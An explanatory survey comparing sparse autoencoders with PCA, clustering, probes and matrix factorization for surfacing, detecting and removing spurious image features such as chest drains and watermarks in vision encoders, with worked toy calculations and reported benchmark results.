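# Do sparse autoencoders beat simpler methods at finding spurious image features?

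## Spurious image features and the methods that look for them

Doctors commonly treat a pneumothorax, or collapsed lung, by inserting a chest drain, which is clearly visible on an X-ray. An image classifier trained to detect pneumothorax on hospital X-rays can therefore score well by recognising the drain. In *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging*, Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues (2019) examined a network trained on CXR14, a public set of 112,120 chest X-rays from 30,805 patients. A radiologist reviewing the network's mistakes noticed that many of the pneumothoraces it missed had no drain. The group then labelled the drains in the test set and scored the two kinds of case separately. The area under the ROC curve (AUC), which is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for a perfect ranking, was 0.87 overall, 0.94 for pneumothoraces with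 a drain and 0.77 for those without. Since 80% of the pneumothoraces in the test set had a drain, the overall score mostly reflected patients whom doctors had already treated. The network did worse on untreated pneumothoraces, which can be fatal.

Other papers report the same pattern. *Detecting Shortcuts in Medical Images* (2022) reports an AUC of 0.85 with drains and 0.77 without on CheXpert, another public X-ray set. *Slicing Through Bias* (2024) links drains to a gap in accuracy between male and female patients, which was significant on the natural mix of images but not after the researchers balanced the sexes for drains. *Look What the Probes Dragged In! Real-World Chest X-ray Shortcuts in MedCLIP* (2026) provides weaker evidence. Its pneumothorax predictions, built on a medical image encoder, were overconfident in general but slightly better calibrated for patients with a drain.

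The drain is a spurious feature, meaning a cue that correlates with the target in the data at hand but is not evidence for it and may fail elsewhere. *Ensuring Medical AI Safety* (Pahde, Wiegand and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes artifacts with no bearing on the task, such as a watermark from a scanner, from those that have a medical meaning but no causal effect on the outcome, such as a dermatologist's skin marking. It also distinguishes objects with a location, like a ruler or a band-aid, from diffuse changes in colour or brightness. The second distinction matters in practice because a reviewer can point to a ruler in a picture but not to a brightness shift.

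### Why audit an encoder before the task is known

Developers of image classifiers often start from an image encoder, a network that turns an image into a vector, or into one vector per patch, for later tasks. CLIP, a well-known type, pairs an image encoder with a text encoder. Training on images and texts from the internet pulls each image's vector towards that of its own text, which puts images and phrases in a shared space where they can be compared directly. DINO encoders learn from images alone. They output a summary vector for the whole image and a vector for each patch, and these vectors capture a lot of structure that nobody labelled. In *DINOv2* (2023), keeping only the patches that score positively on the direction of highest variance was enough to separate the main object from the background. *DINOv3* (2025) reports that its patch vectors beat those of every other encoder tested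 at locating objects without annotations.

An encoder that serves many tasks is called a foundation model. Phuntsho, Abdullah and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptation of Foundation Models in Medical Image Analysis*, counted 705 studies that adapted such a model to medical images, and could confirm validation on independent external data in only 24.5% of them. A flaw in a shared encoder could pass into many of these systems before anyone noticed it.

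Kauffmann, Dippel and colleagues (2024), in *The Clever Hans Effect in Unsupervised Learning*, argue that this already happens. A Clever Hans effect is a prediction that is right for the wrong reasons, named after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to the people around it. In their medical case, they trained a classifier on the output of PubMedCLIP, a version of CLIP with further training on radiology images and captions. The data combined 2,597 X-rays without COVID-19 from one source with 535 from another, some with COVID-19 and some without. The classifier reached 88.6% class-balanced accuracy overall, but only 75.2% on the second source alone, where its false positive rate was 40%.

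To find out why, the researchers used BiLRP, a technique that traces the similarity of two image vectors back to pairs of regions in the two images. In the COVID-positive pairs they show, the similarity came from text-like annotations that appeared on both films. BiLRP did not need a downstream task or a record of where each image came from. The 40% figure is uncertain because it represents ten errors on only 25 negative test images from the second source.

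Their experiment on ordinary photographs is more convincing because they changed the images and measured the effect. The accuracy of a truck-type classifier built on CLIP fell from 85.0% to 80.5% when they inserted a logo into every image. Accuracy barely changed for classifiers built on SimCLR and Barlow Twins, two encoders that learn without text. Kauffmann and colleagues attribute the difference to CLIP's training, in which text inside an image helps match the image to its caption. When they removed the feature maps in an early layer that responded most to text, accuracy with the logo returned to 85.0%.

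So there is a good case for repairing the encoder once instead of repairing each classifier built on it. But an audit done before the task is known can only find candidate spurious features, because whether a feature is spurious depends on the task. Writing in an image is spurious for telling trucks apart but needed for reading a sign. Kauffmann and colleagues allow that sensitivity to human figures, which harmed fish classification, may help in other tasks.

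### What each method computes

All the methods below take an encoder's activation, a vector $x$ with $d$ coordinates, and return directions or groups for a reviewer to inspect. They differ in their formulas and in what someone must supply beforehand.

| Method | Formula | Output | What it needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse autoencoder (SAE) | $f(x)=\mathrm{ReLU}(W_{\mathrm{enc}}(x-b_{\mathrm{dec}})+b_{\mathrm{enc}})$, $\ \hat{x}=W_{\mathrm{dec}}f(x)+b_{\mathrm{dec}}$ | Often thousands of latents, each with a direction and an activation per input | Unlabelled activations |
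| PCA | $u_j$ maximises $u^{\top}\Sigma u$ over unit vectors orthogonal to $u_1,\ldots,u_{j-1}$ | Ordered directions with signed scores | Unlabelled activations |
| k-means | minimise $\sum_i \lVert x_i-\mu_{c(i)}\rVert^2$ | Groups of similar inputs | Unlabelled activations and a number of groups |
| Semi-nonnegative matrix factorization | $X\approx ZA$ with $Z\geq 0$ | Directions (rows of $A$) with nonnegative scores | Unlabelled activations |
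| Linear probe | $q(x)=\langle w,x\rangle+b$ | One direction and a score for one feature | Images labelled for that feature |
| Difference of means | $\Delta=\mathbb{E}[x\mid\text{present}]-\mathbb{E}[x\mid\text{absent}]$ | One direction for one feature | Images labelled for that feature |
| Text-prompt direction | $t=g(p)$, or $g(p_1)-g(p_2)$, with $g$ the text encoder | One direction for one phrase | A phrase, and a text encoder that shares the image space |

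The SAE takes the most explaining. Its encoder multiplies the activation by a large matrix and sets every negative result to zero (the ReLU step), which leaves a long list of values, most of them zero. Each position in the list is a latent. The decoder then rebuilds the activation by adding up one fixed direction per latent, weighted by its value. Training minimises

$$\lVert x-\hat{x}\rVert_2^2+\lambda\,S(f(x)),$$

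where the first term measures the error of the reconstruction and $S$, usually the sum of the activation values, charges for every latent in use. A larger $\lambda$ gives fewer active latents and a worse reconstruction. The TopK variant drops the charge and simply keeps the $k$ largest values. Matryoshka SAEs apply the reconstruction loss to several nested portions of the dictionary at once, so that the early latents come to hold the more general features. Stevens, Chao and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Scientifically Rigorous Interpretation of Vision Models*, trained ReLU SAEs of this kind on patch vectors from both CLIP and DINOv2.

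The reason for wanting sparsity is the superposition hypothesis, according to which encoders represent more concepts than they have neurons and so store each concept as a direction that overlaps with others. If each patch contains only a few of the possible concepts, a dictionary limited to a few entries at a time might give each concept its own entry.

The simpler unsupervised methods also reconstruct activations from a set of vectors. K-means uses only one vector at a time, the centre of the nearest cluster. PCA can use all its vectors at once, with positive or negative weights, but they must be orthogonal and cannot outnumber the coordinates of $x$. Semi-nonnegative matrix factorization forbids negative weights but doesn't constrain the vectors. *Towards Open-Ended Visual Scientific Discovery with Sparse Autoencoders* (Beattie, Stevens and colleagues, 2025) used an SAE with 16,384 latents,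 k-means with 16,384 clusters, and PCA with at most 1,024 components. A larger dictionary offers more chances of a match but takes more work to inspect.

Pahde and colleagues name two drawbacks of using matrix factorizations such as PCA to find artifacts. A person must still inspect the directions to learn which one, if any, represents the artifact. Such a direction also may not exist, because the factorization groups activations statistically without guidance. Both drawbacks also apply to an SAE, because its loss contains no term for what a reviewer wants to find.

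Using a text prompt to look for a spurious feature requires no labelled images, but the person writing the prompt must already have thought of the feature, such as a chest drain. It also doesn't work for an image encoder with no matching text encoder, such as a plain DINO model. *Discover-then-Name* (2024) instead trains an SAE on CLIP features without labels, then names the latents using CLIP's text embeddings of a large vocabulary.

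### Surfacing, detecting and removing

An audit of spurious features can involve three tasks. Surfacing means bringing an unknown feature to someone's attention. Detecting means recognising an already named feature in new images. Removing means stopping the model's output from depending on the feature. Pahde and colleagues use a similar sequence, in which the auditor reveals a bias, models it as a direction in the activations and then revises the network.

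Success at one of these does not carry over to the others. Fel, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations*, show this on Waterbirds, a benchmark of landbirds and waterbirds pictured against land or water. They made the background match the class in all 2,066 training images, so nothing in the labels favored the bird over the background. They trained a classifier on frozen DINOv2 vectors and penalized its dependence on the background, measured along one chosen direction. Worst-group accuracy, the accuracy on the combination of bird and background where the classifier did worst, was about 90% with the difference-of-means direction and about 80% with the direction of a logistic probe fitted on the same balanced images.

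The probe does worse here because it is designed for detection. If an activation's first coordinate is background plus bird, its second is bird alone, and background and bird vary independently, then changing the background moves only the first coordinate, so the difference of means points along $(1,0)$. The best linear detector of the background subtracts the bird from the first coordinate, so its direction is $(1,-1)$. A classifier that cannot depend on $(1,-1)$ can still use the sum of the two coordinates, which contains the background, whereas one that cannot depend on $(1,0)$ can use only the bird. In general, if $v$ is the direction in which the activation moves with the feature and $\Sigma$ is the covariance of the activations, the least-squares probe points along $\Sigma^{-1}v$. The two directions agree for every $v$ only when the activations vary equally in all directions.

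Fel and colleagues place both methods on one scale, together with PCA. Let $R^2(v)$ be the squared correlation between the projection onto a unit direction $v$ and the feature's label, and let $V(v)$ be the variance along $v$. They look for the direction that maximises

$$R^2(v)\,V(v)^{\gamma}.$$

At $\gamma=0$ only prediction counts, and the direction is the least-squares probe. At $\gamma=1$ it is the difference of means, and it approaches the first principal component as $\gamma$ goes to infinity. On Waterbirds, worst-group accuracy was 61% to 63% at the probe end of the scale. It levelled off at its highest for $\gamma$ between 1 and 2, then fell as the direction turned towards the first principal component. The experimenters had planted and labelled the spurious feature in this test, the background, so the results don't show whether the method can surface unknown ones.

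An SAE latent has two directions. Its encoder row acts as a detector, and its decoder column is the direction it writes back into the activation. Fel and colleagues recommend using the encoder row to detect a feature and the decoder column to remove it, so a latent can't be fully judged without knowing which direction the researchers used.

### Encoded and relied on

A feature is encoded if it can be recovered from the activations, and relied on if changing it would change the output. With frozen DINOv2 vectors and a linear classifier, the penalties in Fel and colleagues' main Waterbirds runs raised worst-group accuracy above 95%, but the original direction still detected the background as well as before. The background was still encoded, but the classifier had stopped using it. Detecting watermarks in an encoder's activations with a probe is therefore very little evidence that a classifier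 built on those activations relies on them.

A linear probe can also fail to detect a feature that the model still encodes. Fel and colleagues applied LEACE, a method that equalizes the average activations with and without a feature, to a middle layer of a trainable DINOv2. A refitted linear probe then detected the background with an AUC of only 0.59, but a nonlinear probe on the same layer stayed above 0.98, and linear detectors worked again within two layers.

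Showing that a model relies on a feature requires an intervention. Stevens and colleagues encode an activation with an SAE, change the value of one latent, decode the result and compare the model's output before and after. They also add back the part of the activation that the SAE failed to reconstruct, so that its errors are not mistaken for an effect of the latent. They argue that the older practice of finding directions that correlate with a human concept does not show that the concept drives the output. By this standard, the chest-drain figures are only suggestive. Drains may be more common in patients with larger, more visible collapses, and a network that ignored the tube would then still score better on those patients. Kauffmann and colleagues provide better evidence, because they inserted a logo and changed nothing else in the pictures.

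### What beating a baseline would mean

The standard metrics for detection and removal are AUC on held-out images and worst-group accuracy. Surfacing needs a different measure. One method is better than another at surfacing if it leads to more real spurious features when both have the same inspection budget and may use the same labels. The inspection budget is the number of candidate features that a person or an AI reviewer can examine.

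Many comparisons test something easier than finding an unlabelled spurious feature. A researcher takes a labelled concept, searches the whole dictionary for the latent that matches it best and reports the quality of the match. This shows that a good latent exists among 16,384, but an auditor without the label would still have to find it. A butterfly study by Beattie and colleagues comes closer to the auditor's situation, though it concerns biological traits rather than spurious features. They ranked the latents by how well each separated two look-alike subspecies, on a scale from 0 for chance to 1 for perfect separation, and an expert examined the top five for each pair. Five is a strict limit, and it tests the ranking as much as the dictionary. The reviewer can also be a language model, as in a chest-drain study by Fel and colleagues, where a model reviewed 120 latents. Whatever the limit,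 ten latents that all respond to the same tube should count as one discovery, and examining a principal component should count as two inspections because its positive and negative ends can show different things.

A label-free audit searches for spurious features without labels for those features, but it may still use labels for the task. The butterfly ranking, for example, depended on subspecies labels. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues ran k-means separately within each class and picked out clusters with very different error rates, so they used both the diagnosis and the model's mistakes. Among the pneumothorax images, drains appeared in 17% of the high-error cluster and 84% of the low-error cluster, although the search used no drain labels. On a set of bone X-rays, the same method barely separated images with metal hardware from the rest (29% against 26%). Comparing the pneumothorax result with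 that of an SAE that had no access to diagnoses would be unfair to the SAE.

Researchers disagree about what a fair comparison would show. Beattie and colleagues represent the view that SAEs find more. Their SAEs matched labelled visual concepts better than k-means, PCA or semi-nonnegative matrix factorization on most measures, although the concepts were ordinary objects. The opposing view is that PCA and clustering are enough, at least for cues that account for much of the variance or that split a class into visible groups, as the drains did. Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Position: Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns*, would instead choose the method by task, using SAEs to discover unknown concepts even if other methods are better for acting on known ones. If they are right, an SAE can do worse than a linear probe on every detection benchmark and still be more useful to an auditor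 who does not yet know what to look for.

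## When a sparse dictionary isolates a rare artifact and PCA or clustering does not

PCA ranks directions by the variance they explain, so a cue that appears in few images ranks low even if it is obvious in those images. By contrast, an SAE's sparsity penalty removes a smaller share of a strong, rare signal than of a weak, constant one. The invented example below illustrates how much this can matter, using arbitrary numbers rather than findings from a real encoder.

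Suppose that every activation has the form

$$x=\sum_{i=1}^{50} g_i e_i+a\,b\,w.$$

The $g_i$ are independent Gaussian values with variance 1 and represent ordinary image content. The watermark direction $w$ is orthogonal to all fifty content directions. The switch $b$ is 1 in a fraction $p$ of images and 0 in the rest, and the strength $a$ is 3.

### Three rankings of one watermark

PCA ranks directions by variance. Along $w$ the activation is $a=3$ with probability $p$ and 0 otherwise, so its variance is $p(1-p)a^2$. At $p=0.02$ this is $0.02\times0.98\times9\approx0.18$. Each content direction has variance 1, so the watermark ranks last of the 51 directions. It ranks above the content directions only when $p(1-p)>1/9$, which requires $p$ above about 0.13.

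K-means with two clusters splits the data once, and the best split is the one that most reduces the mean squared distance to the cluster centres. Separating watermarked images from the rest reduces it by $p(1-p)a^2$. Splitting a content direction at zero gives two halves with means $\pm\sqrt{2/\pi}$, which reduces it by $2/\pi\approx0.64$. With $a=3$, separating the watermarked images is therefore the better split when $p(1-p)>0.64/9\approx0.071$, or $p$ is above about 0.077.

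For the SAE, give each latent a decoder direction of length 1 and fix the decoder bias at zero. If the activation along that direction is $x$ and the latent takes the value $f\geq0$, the loss is

$$(x-f)^2+\lambda f.$$

The derivative is zero at $f=x-\lambda/2$, and when $x$ is below $\lambda/2$ the best value is $f=0$. (An encoder bias of $-\lambda/2$ produces exactly these values.) Without the latent the loss is $x^2$, and with it the loss is $\lambda x-\lambda^2/4$, so the latent saves $(x-\lambda/2)^2$ whenever it is active. With $\lambda=1$, a watermark latent saves $p(3-0.5)^2=6.25p$ on average. A latent on one side of a content direction saves

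$$\int_{1/2}^{\infty}\left(g-\tfrac12\right)^2\varphi(g)\,dg\approx0.21,$$

where $\varphi$ is the standard Gaussian density. The watermark wins when $p$ exceeds $0.21/6.25$, or about 0.034.

| Method | Watermark | One content direction | Watermark ranks first above | Watermark at $p=0.02$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PCA (variance) | $9p(1-p)$ | 1 | $p\approx0.13$ | 0.18 |
| k-means, two clusters (saving) | $9p(1-p)$ | 0.64 | $p\approx0.077$ | 0.18 |
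| SAE, $\lambda=1$ (saving per latent) | $6.25p$ | 0.21 | $p\approx0.034$ | 0.125 |

The SAE's threshold falls from about 0.056 to about 0.019 as the penalty $\lambda$ rises from 0 to 2, because a larger penalty removes more of the moderate content values while leaving most of a signal of strength 3.

At $p=0.02$ and $\lambda=1$, the SAE also ranks the watermark behind the content. Each of the fifty content directions can use two latents, one for each sign, and each of these latents reduces the loss by more than the watermark's 0.125. An SAE with fewer than about 100 latents would therefore use them all for content and miss the watermark, so isolating it depends on dictionary width as well as sparsity.

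The example favours the SAE in two ways. First, it limits k-means to two clusters. As clusters are added, each further split of the content reduces the k-means error less than the one before, while a separate cluster for the watermarked images would still give most of its original reduction. By a rough estimate, the best grouping would give a watermark on 2% of images its own cluster once k-means had between ten and twenty clusters, although the algorithm may not find that grouping. Second, the example assumes that the reviewer stops early. PCA's 51st component is exactly the watermark, so a reviewer who examined every component would find it. PCA does worse on a real encoder that stores more features than it has coordinates, because there are then too few components for each feature to have its own.

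### How rare is too rare

Peng, Kleinberg and Garg give a general condition for when a dictionary recovers a feature. Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, order features by how often they occur. Let $p_i$ be the frequency of feature $i$, and let $T(m)$ be the combined frequency of all features after the $m$ most common. They prove that a dictionary with $m$ latents and a near-optimal loss recovers feature $i$ whenever

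$$p_i\geq C\,T(m),$$

where $C$ does not depend on $m$. A wider dictionary has a smaller tail and so recovers rarer features. The guarantee is weak, however. If frequencies fall with the square of the rank, it covers a number of features on the order of $\sqrt{m}$, or about 128 for 16,384 latents before allowing for the unknown constant. In simulations the researchers recovered a much larger share. The condition also leaves out strength, which is what allowed the toy watermark to compete with content that is present in every image.

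Synthetic tests show that a wide SAE may still miss rare features. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) generated activations with 100 coordinates from 3,200 known features, and gave each SAE exactly 3,200 latents and the correct average number of active ones. When feature frequencies ranged from about 0.0003% to 6%, three of the four SAE types recovered only 7% to 9% of the features, almost all of them among the most frequent, while the TopK type recovered 43%. If the recovered features were exactly the most frequent ones, the cut-off would be a frequency of roughly 3% for the three weaker types and 0.1% for TopK, so the three weaker types would miss a watermark that appears in 2% of images. SAEs trained on fish photographs also recovered rare body parts less well than common ones.

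These failures may come from training rather than sparsity. When Korznikov and colleagues gave every feature the same frequency of 0.6%, TopK recovered 99.9% of them, while one of the other types recovered three out of 3,200. *Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow* (2026) reports a mean F1 score of 0.95 on the rarest quarter of features in a different synthetic benchmark, with 16,384 features and as many latents. (F1 combines the share of detections that are right with the share of true cases found, and 1 is perfect.) The two benchmarks define rarity differently, so their scores don't conflict, but the second shows that relatively rare features can be recovered well.

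The toy calculation also assumes that training reaches the best solution. Plascencia (2026), in *A Dominant Diffuse Phase in the Sparse Autoencoder Phase Diagram*, ran 200 fits on synthetic data in which some features occurred only alongside others. None recovered the full dictionary, and none merged the features as the best solution would have. Reconstruction was nearly perfect, but the closest latent to a true feature typically had a cosine similarity of only 0.5 to 0.7 with it, and about ten times too many latents were active. Calculating which latent saves the most loss therefore helps show what the objective rewards, but is less reliable for predicting what a trained SAE contains.

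### Looking within one class

These thresholds all apply to the images given to the method, so running it on a single class can remove the SAE's advantage. Suppose the data has fifteen classes of equal size and all the watermarked images belong to one of them. A rate of 2% overall is then 30% within that class, where the watermark's variance is $0.3\times0.7\times9=1.89$. If the content still has variance 1, PCA on that class alone ranks the watermark first. Two-cluster k-means also separates it, with a saving of 1.89 against 0.64, and so does the SAE, with 1.88 against 0.21.

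This helps explain why Oakden-Rayner and colleagues' class-by-class clustering could find chest drains. Other researchers have applied PCA class by class to ImageNet. Analyzing each class separately should help most with the cues that an auditor most wants to find, because a cue can predict a class only if it is more common in some classes than in others. A watermark spread evenly over all fifteen classes would still appear in only 2% of the images in each, but it would be useless for telling the classes apart.

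Running PCA or k-means within a class requires task labels and can miss a cue that is too common. If every image in the class carries the watermark, the watermark has zero variance there, and neither method can find it without images from other classes. In the toy setting, PCA stops ranking the watermark first once it appears in more than about 87% of the class.

### Two artifacts with the same variance

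Even when PCA ranks artifacts highly, it may fail to separate them. Suppose that a ruler and a sticker each appear in 30% of a class, independently of each other and with the same strength. Let $y_1$ and $y_2$ be the activations along their two directions, each with variance $v=1.89$. For any angle $\theta$,

$$\operatorname{Var}(y_1\cos\theta+y_2\sin\theta)=v\cos^2\theta+v\sin^2\theta=v.$$

Every direction in the plane explains the same variance, so any rotated pair of components fits as well as the true pair. If PCA returns the pair at 45 degrees, a ruler and a sticker both add $3/\sqrt2\approx2.12$ to the first component. A reviewer would then see both rulers and stickers among that component's highest-scoring images. Slightly different variances would break the tie in theory, but noise in a finite sample can still rotate the two components.

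The sparsity penalty favors the true directions over the rotated ones. With latents on the true directions, the SAE can represent a ruler using one latent with a value of 3. On the rotated directions it needs two latents with a value of 2.12 each, which raises the penalized total from 3 to 4.24. The sticker would need a negative value on the second rotated direction, which a ReLU latent cannot take, so the SAE would need another latent. Peng and colleagues prove a related result for features that occur in sufficiently varied combinations. Any smaller dictionary that reproduces the activations exactly must, for some inputs, use at least twice as many latents as the true dictionary.

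In the toy example, the SAE can isolate the ruler and the sticker only because those artifacts are sparse. The fifty content directions are Gaussian with equal variance, so their distribution is the same under any rotation, and the SAE's latents for them would be as arbitrary as PCA's components. *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) similarly reports, from theory and synthetic tests, that SAEs generally fail to recover all the features unless those features are extremely sparse. K-means has no rotation problem, but it groups images by their combination of artifacts. Here it would need four clusters (neither artifact, ruler only, sticker only, both), and the number doubles with each additional artifact.

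### Artifacts that correlate with content

The toy watermark is independent of the content, which is unrealistic for a spurious feature. If the watermarked images in the class also lie one unit further along a content direction, perhaps because they come from a different scanner, the first principal component points about 31 degrees away from the watermark's direction. Part of this error is unavoidable, because watermarked and unmarked images now differ by 3 units along the watermark's direction and 1 unit along the content direction, and no unsupervised method can separate two changes that always occur together.

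SAEs that are too narrow have a similar problem, because they can mix correlated features in one latent. In *Feature Hedging*, Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso (2025) trained a single-latent SAE on two synthetic features. When the features were independent, the latent matched the more common one. When the second feature occurred only alongside the first, the latent included the second at about a quarter of the first one's weight, and a stronger sparsity penalty did not help. A stronger penalty did prevent mixing when the features had only a mild positive correlation, and an SAE with one latent per feature separated those features correctly. On language models, mixing decreased as the SAE was widened from 128 to 65,536 latents but never reached zero.

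The same experiments raise doubts about the toy model's fixed decoder bias. With independent features, the bias learned the direction of the feature that had no latent. Redoing the calculation with a learned bias raises the SAE's threshold from 0.034 to about 0.046, mainly because the bias lets one latent cover more of a content direction. The order of the three methods stays the same, but the gap between the SAE and k-means narrows.

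### Splitting and absorption

A wide dictionary can also divide one feature among several latents, which is called feature splitting. Some splits are useful, such as separate latents for two kinds of watermark. But the SAE objective can favour splitting even when the data has no finer structure. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a test on data from two Gaussian clusters in 100 dimensions, where a randomly constructed dictionary of 1,000 latents had a lower loss than the best dictionary of two. The paper also describes a language model in which a simple yes-or-no attribute was split among at least ten latents, each active on a small set of prompts with no obvious common meaning. If a watermark were split this way, a reviewer could look at every one of its latents without recognising it.

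Absorption is a more specific failure, in which a specific latent takes over some of the cases that a general latent should cover. Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, show why the sparsity penalty encourages it. Take a general feature with direction $w_1$, such as text in the image, and a specific one with direction $w_2$, such as one hospital's watermark, which never occurs without the first. Both directions have length 1 and are orthogonal, and both features have strength 1. For any $\delta$ between 0 and 1, define two latents by

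$$u_1=w_1-\delta w_2,\quad u_2=w_2,\qquad d_1=w_1,\quad d_2=w_2+\delta w_1,$$

where the $u$ are encoder rows and the $d$ are decoder directions. On an image with both features, the latents take the values $1-\delta$ and 1. The reconstruction is $(1-\delta)w_1+w_2+\delta w_1=w_1+w_2$, which is exact for every $\delta$. If a share $p_{11}$ of images has both features and a share $p_{10}$ has only the general one, the average penalty is proportional to

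$$p_{11}(2-\delta)+p_{10}.$$

The sparsity penalty is lowest at $\delta=1$, where the text latent does not activate on any image with the hospital's watermark. Requiring decoder directions of length 1, as in the toy example, weakens this incentive but does not remove it, because the penalty on an image with both features still falls from 2 to $\sqrt2$, though no longer to 1.

Absorption may interfere little with surfacing, since the watermark still has its own latent. It interferes more with detecting, because a reviewer who used the text latent to count images with text would miss all the watermarked ones. It could also complicate removal. If chest drains appeared only in patients with a collapsed lung, the drain would be the specific feature and the disease the general one. The drain latent could then absorb the disease's direction, and deleting it would also delete evidence of the disease.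 This is extrapolated from the algebra, as the experiments used language models. In those experiments, a latent for words starting with S did not activate on "short", and a separate latent for that word carried its first-letter information. Chanin and colleagues also found partial absorption in synthetic data when the specific feature came with the general one only 95% of the time. The general latent's value dropped from 1.00 to 0.67 when both were present.

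Researchers disagree about whether wider dictionaries reduce absorption or increase it. In the first-letter experiments, absorption increased with both width and sparsity. Peng and colleagues, who trained SAEs with 512 to 131,072 latents on text embeddings, found that a lost general feature could return at the largest sizes. In their smallest SAE, a latent for words starting with "a" responded to 96% of words starting with "ab". The closest equivalent responded to 24% in the SAE with 2,048 latents and 95% in the one with 131,072. The dip disappeared when they let the smaller SAEs use more latents per input, which suggests that it was largely caused by too strict a sparsity setting. An auditor who increases sparsity to isolate a rare watermark, an approach the toy calculation supports, may therefore make the general latents less reliable.

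### Artifacts that do not fit one direction

A watermark that varies in position or wording may not have a single direction. If it comes in four equally common versions with mutually orthogonal directions, each version appears in 0.5% of images, and a latent for it saves only 0.03. The watermark as a whole would have to appear in more than about 13% of images before a latent for any one version outranked a content latent. PCA would do no better, because it could not separate four versions with equal variance.

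In *Projecting Assumptions*, Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues (2025) analyse the assumptions built into each type of SAE about the shape of a concept. A ReLU latent is active on one side of a flat boundary, so it can isolate a concept only if such a boundary separates that concept from everything else. The toy watermark meets this condition. In a two-dimensional test, ReLU latents scored a perfect F1 on a cluster that a straight line could separate from the others, but at most 0.5 on a cluster that no straight line could separate. TopK SAEs keep only the $k$ largest activations, which allows more flexible boundaries, but fixing $k$ implies that every concept needs the same number of latents. In a test with clusters of 6 to 126 dimensions, TopK explained 80% of a cluster's variance only when $k$ exceeded the cluster's dimension. A compact logo and a diffuse change in lighting could therefore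 need different settings or different types of SAE.

Hindupur and colleagues also designed an SAE whose latents respond to an activation's distance from learned reference points, which makes it resemble clustering. They compared it with three standard types of SAE on DINOv2 patch vectors from ten ImageNet classes, using 200 latents each. The distance-based SAE had the latents that best matched single classes, and some of its other latents responded to foreground or background. These scores support choosing a method that suits the concept's geometry, but they don't show which SAE would find a rare artifact such as a watermark, because they cover only common object classes.

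## The case that sparse autoencoders surface more than PCA and clustering

Supporters of SAEs argue that an SAE can offer many thousands of overlapping directions and use several of them for the same patch, while neither PCA nor k-means can do both. If an encoder represents far more concepts than it has coordinates, an SAE should therefore give more of those concepts their own direction. Because nobody chooses the directions beforehand, some of them should correspond to cues that an auditor had not thought of.

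The last step is hard to test because nobody has a list of the unknown cues in an encoder. Instead, researchers usually test whether a method rediscovers labelled concepts.

### Rediscovering objects in ADE20K

Beattie and colleagues ran the main comparison of this kind, on ordinary visual concepts. They fitted every method to DINOv3 patch vectors from ImageNet photographs, then tested it on ADE20K, a set of scenes in which annotators had outlined each object and surface. The test covered 151 classes, such as "person", "road" and "toilet". None of the methods used these labels to learn its directions or clusters.

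To match a class with a latent, the researchers used a logistic probe that sees only one latent at a time. Let $z_i$ be the value of latent $i$ on a patch, let $y$ be 1 if the patch belongs to the class and 0 otherwise, and let $\sigma$ be the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. The probe solves

$$\min_{i,w,b}\ \mathbb{E}\big[-y\log\sigma(wz_i+b)-(1-y)\log(1-\sigma(wz_i+b))\big].$$

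The probe fits a weight $w$ and an offset $b$ for each latent and keeps the latent that best predicts the class. For PCA and k-means, it uses components or clusters instead of latents. An ordinary linear probe could combine hundreds of PCA components and might detect a toilet very well, but a reviewer looking at the components one by one would not see a toilet in any of them. Beattie and colleagues restrict the probe to one latent for this reason.

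They report four scores, all on validation images:

- Probe $R$ is $1-\mathcal{L}/\mathcal{L}_\pi$, where $\mathcal{L}$ is the probe's loss and $\mathcal{L}_\pi$ is the loss of a probe that knows only how common the class is. A useless latent scores 0.
- Average precision ranks all patches by the probe's output and measures the area under the precision-recall curve. It is 1 if every patch of the class comes first. For a random ranking it is about equal to the class's share of all patches.
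- Coverage is the share of classes whose best latent reaches an average precision of 0.3.
- Purity takes the 16 patches with the highest values on a latent and measures how many have the same label.

The table also gives the reconstruction error on ImageNet, as a fraction of the error from always predicting the average activation.

| Method | Active entries per patch | Reconstruction error | Probe $R$ | Mean average precision | Purity | Coverage |
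|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| k-means | 1 | 0.508 | 0.001 | 0.031 | 0.795 | 0.026 |
| PCA | 256 | 0.288 | 0.259 | 0.093 | 0.612 | 0.079 |
| Semi-nonnegative matrix factorization | 256 | 0.298 | 0.209 | 0.088 | 0.696 | 0.079 |
| ReLU SAE | 379 | 0.166 | 0.441 | 0.224 | 0.748 | 0.264 |
| Matryoshka TopK SAE | 64 | 0.207 | 0.479 | 0.389 | 0.788 | 0.576 |

K-means covered 4 classes, PCA and the matrix factorization 12 each, the ReLU SAE 40, and the Matryoshka TopK SAE 87. The best SAE used a quarter as many entries per patch as PCA did, so using more entries at once doesn't explain these differences. Better reconstruction doesn't explain them either. A Matryoshka SAE without TopK had a reconstruction error of 0.591, worse than k-means, and still covered at least 40% of the classes with fewer than seven active latents per patch.

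The example images mostly match the scores. PCA had a component for people, but it responded only to parts of them, and its best component for toilets had no obvious meaning. The SAE's latents covered the whole object in both cases. The matrix factorization also found both classes, and Beattie and colleagues call it a strong baseline.

### From a matching latent to a discovery

An auditor would have to pick out the right latents without these labels. Suppose the auditor can make 120 inspections, the number of latents that a language model reviewed in Fel and colleagues' chest-drain study, and chooses what to inspect at random. The Matryoshka TopK SAE has at most 87 best-matching latents for the covered classes, so the auditor would find at most $120\times87/16{,}384\approx0.6$ of them on average. With PCA, 120 inspections cover both ends of 60 components. If 12 of the 256 components are the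 best matches for covered classes, the auditor would find about 2.8 of them on average.

This calculation underestimates the SAE, because latents other than the best one may also show a class clearly, and no sensible reviewer would choose at random. But it shows that the SAE's better coverage helps it surface more features only if the right latents can be ranked near the top of the list without using the concept labels.

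The SAE's larger dictionary also gave it 64 times as many chances to match each class as PCA, whose result in the table uses 256 components. Luck explains little of the gap, because the researchers chose the latent on training images and scored it on others. The larger dictionary still counts in the SAE's favor, because PCA cannot produce more directions than there are coordinates. Semi-nonnegative matrix factorization has no such limit, so a factorization with 16,384 directions would show how much of the SAE's lead comes from its size and how much from its training objective.

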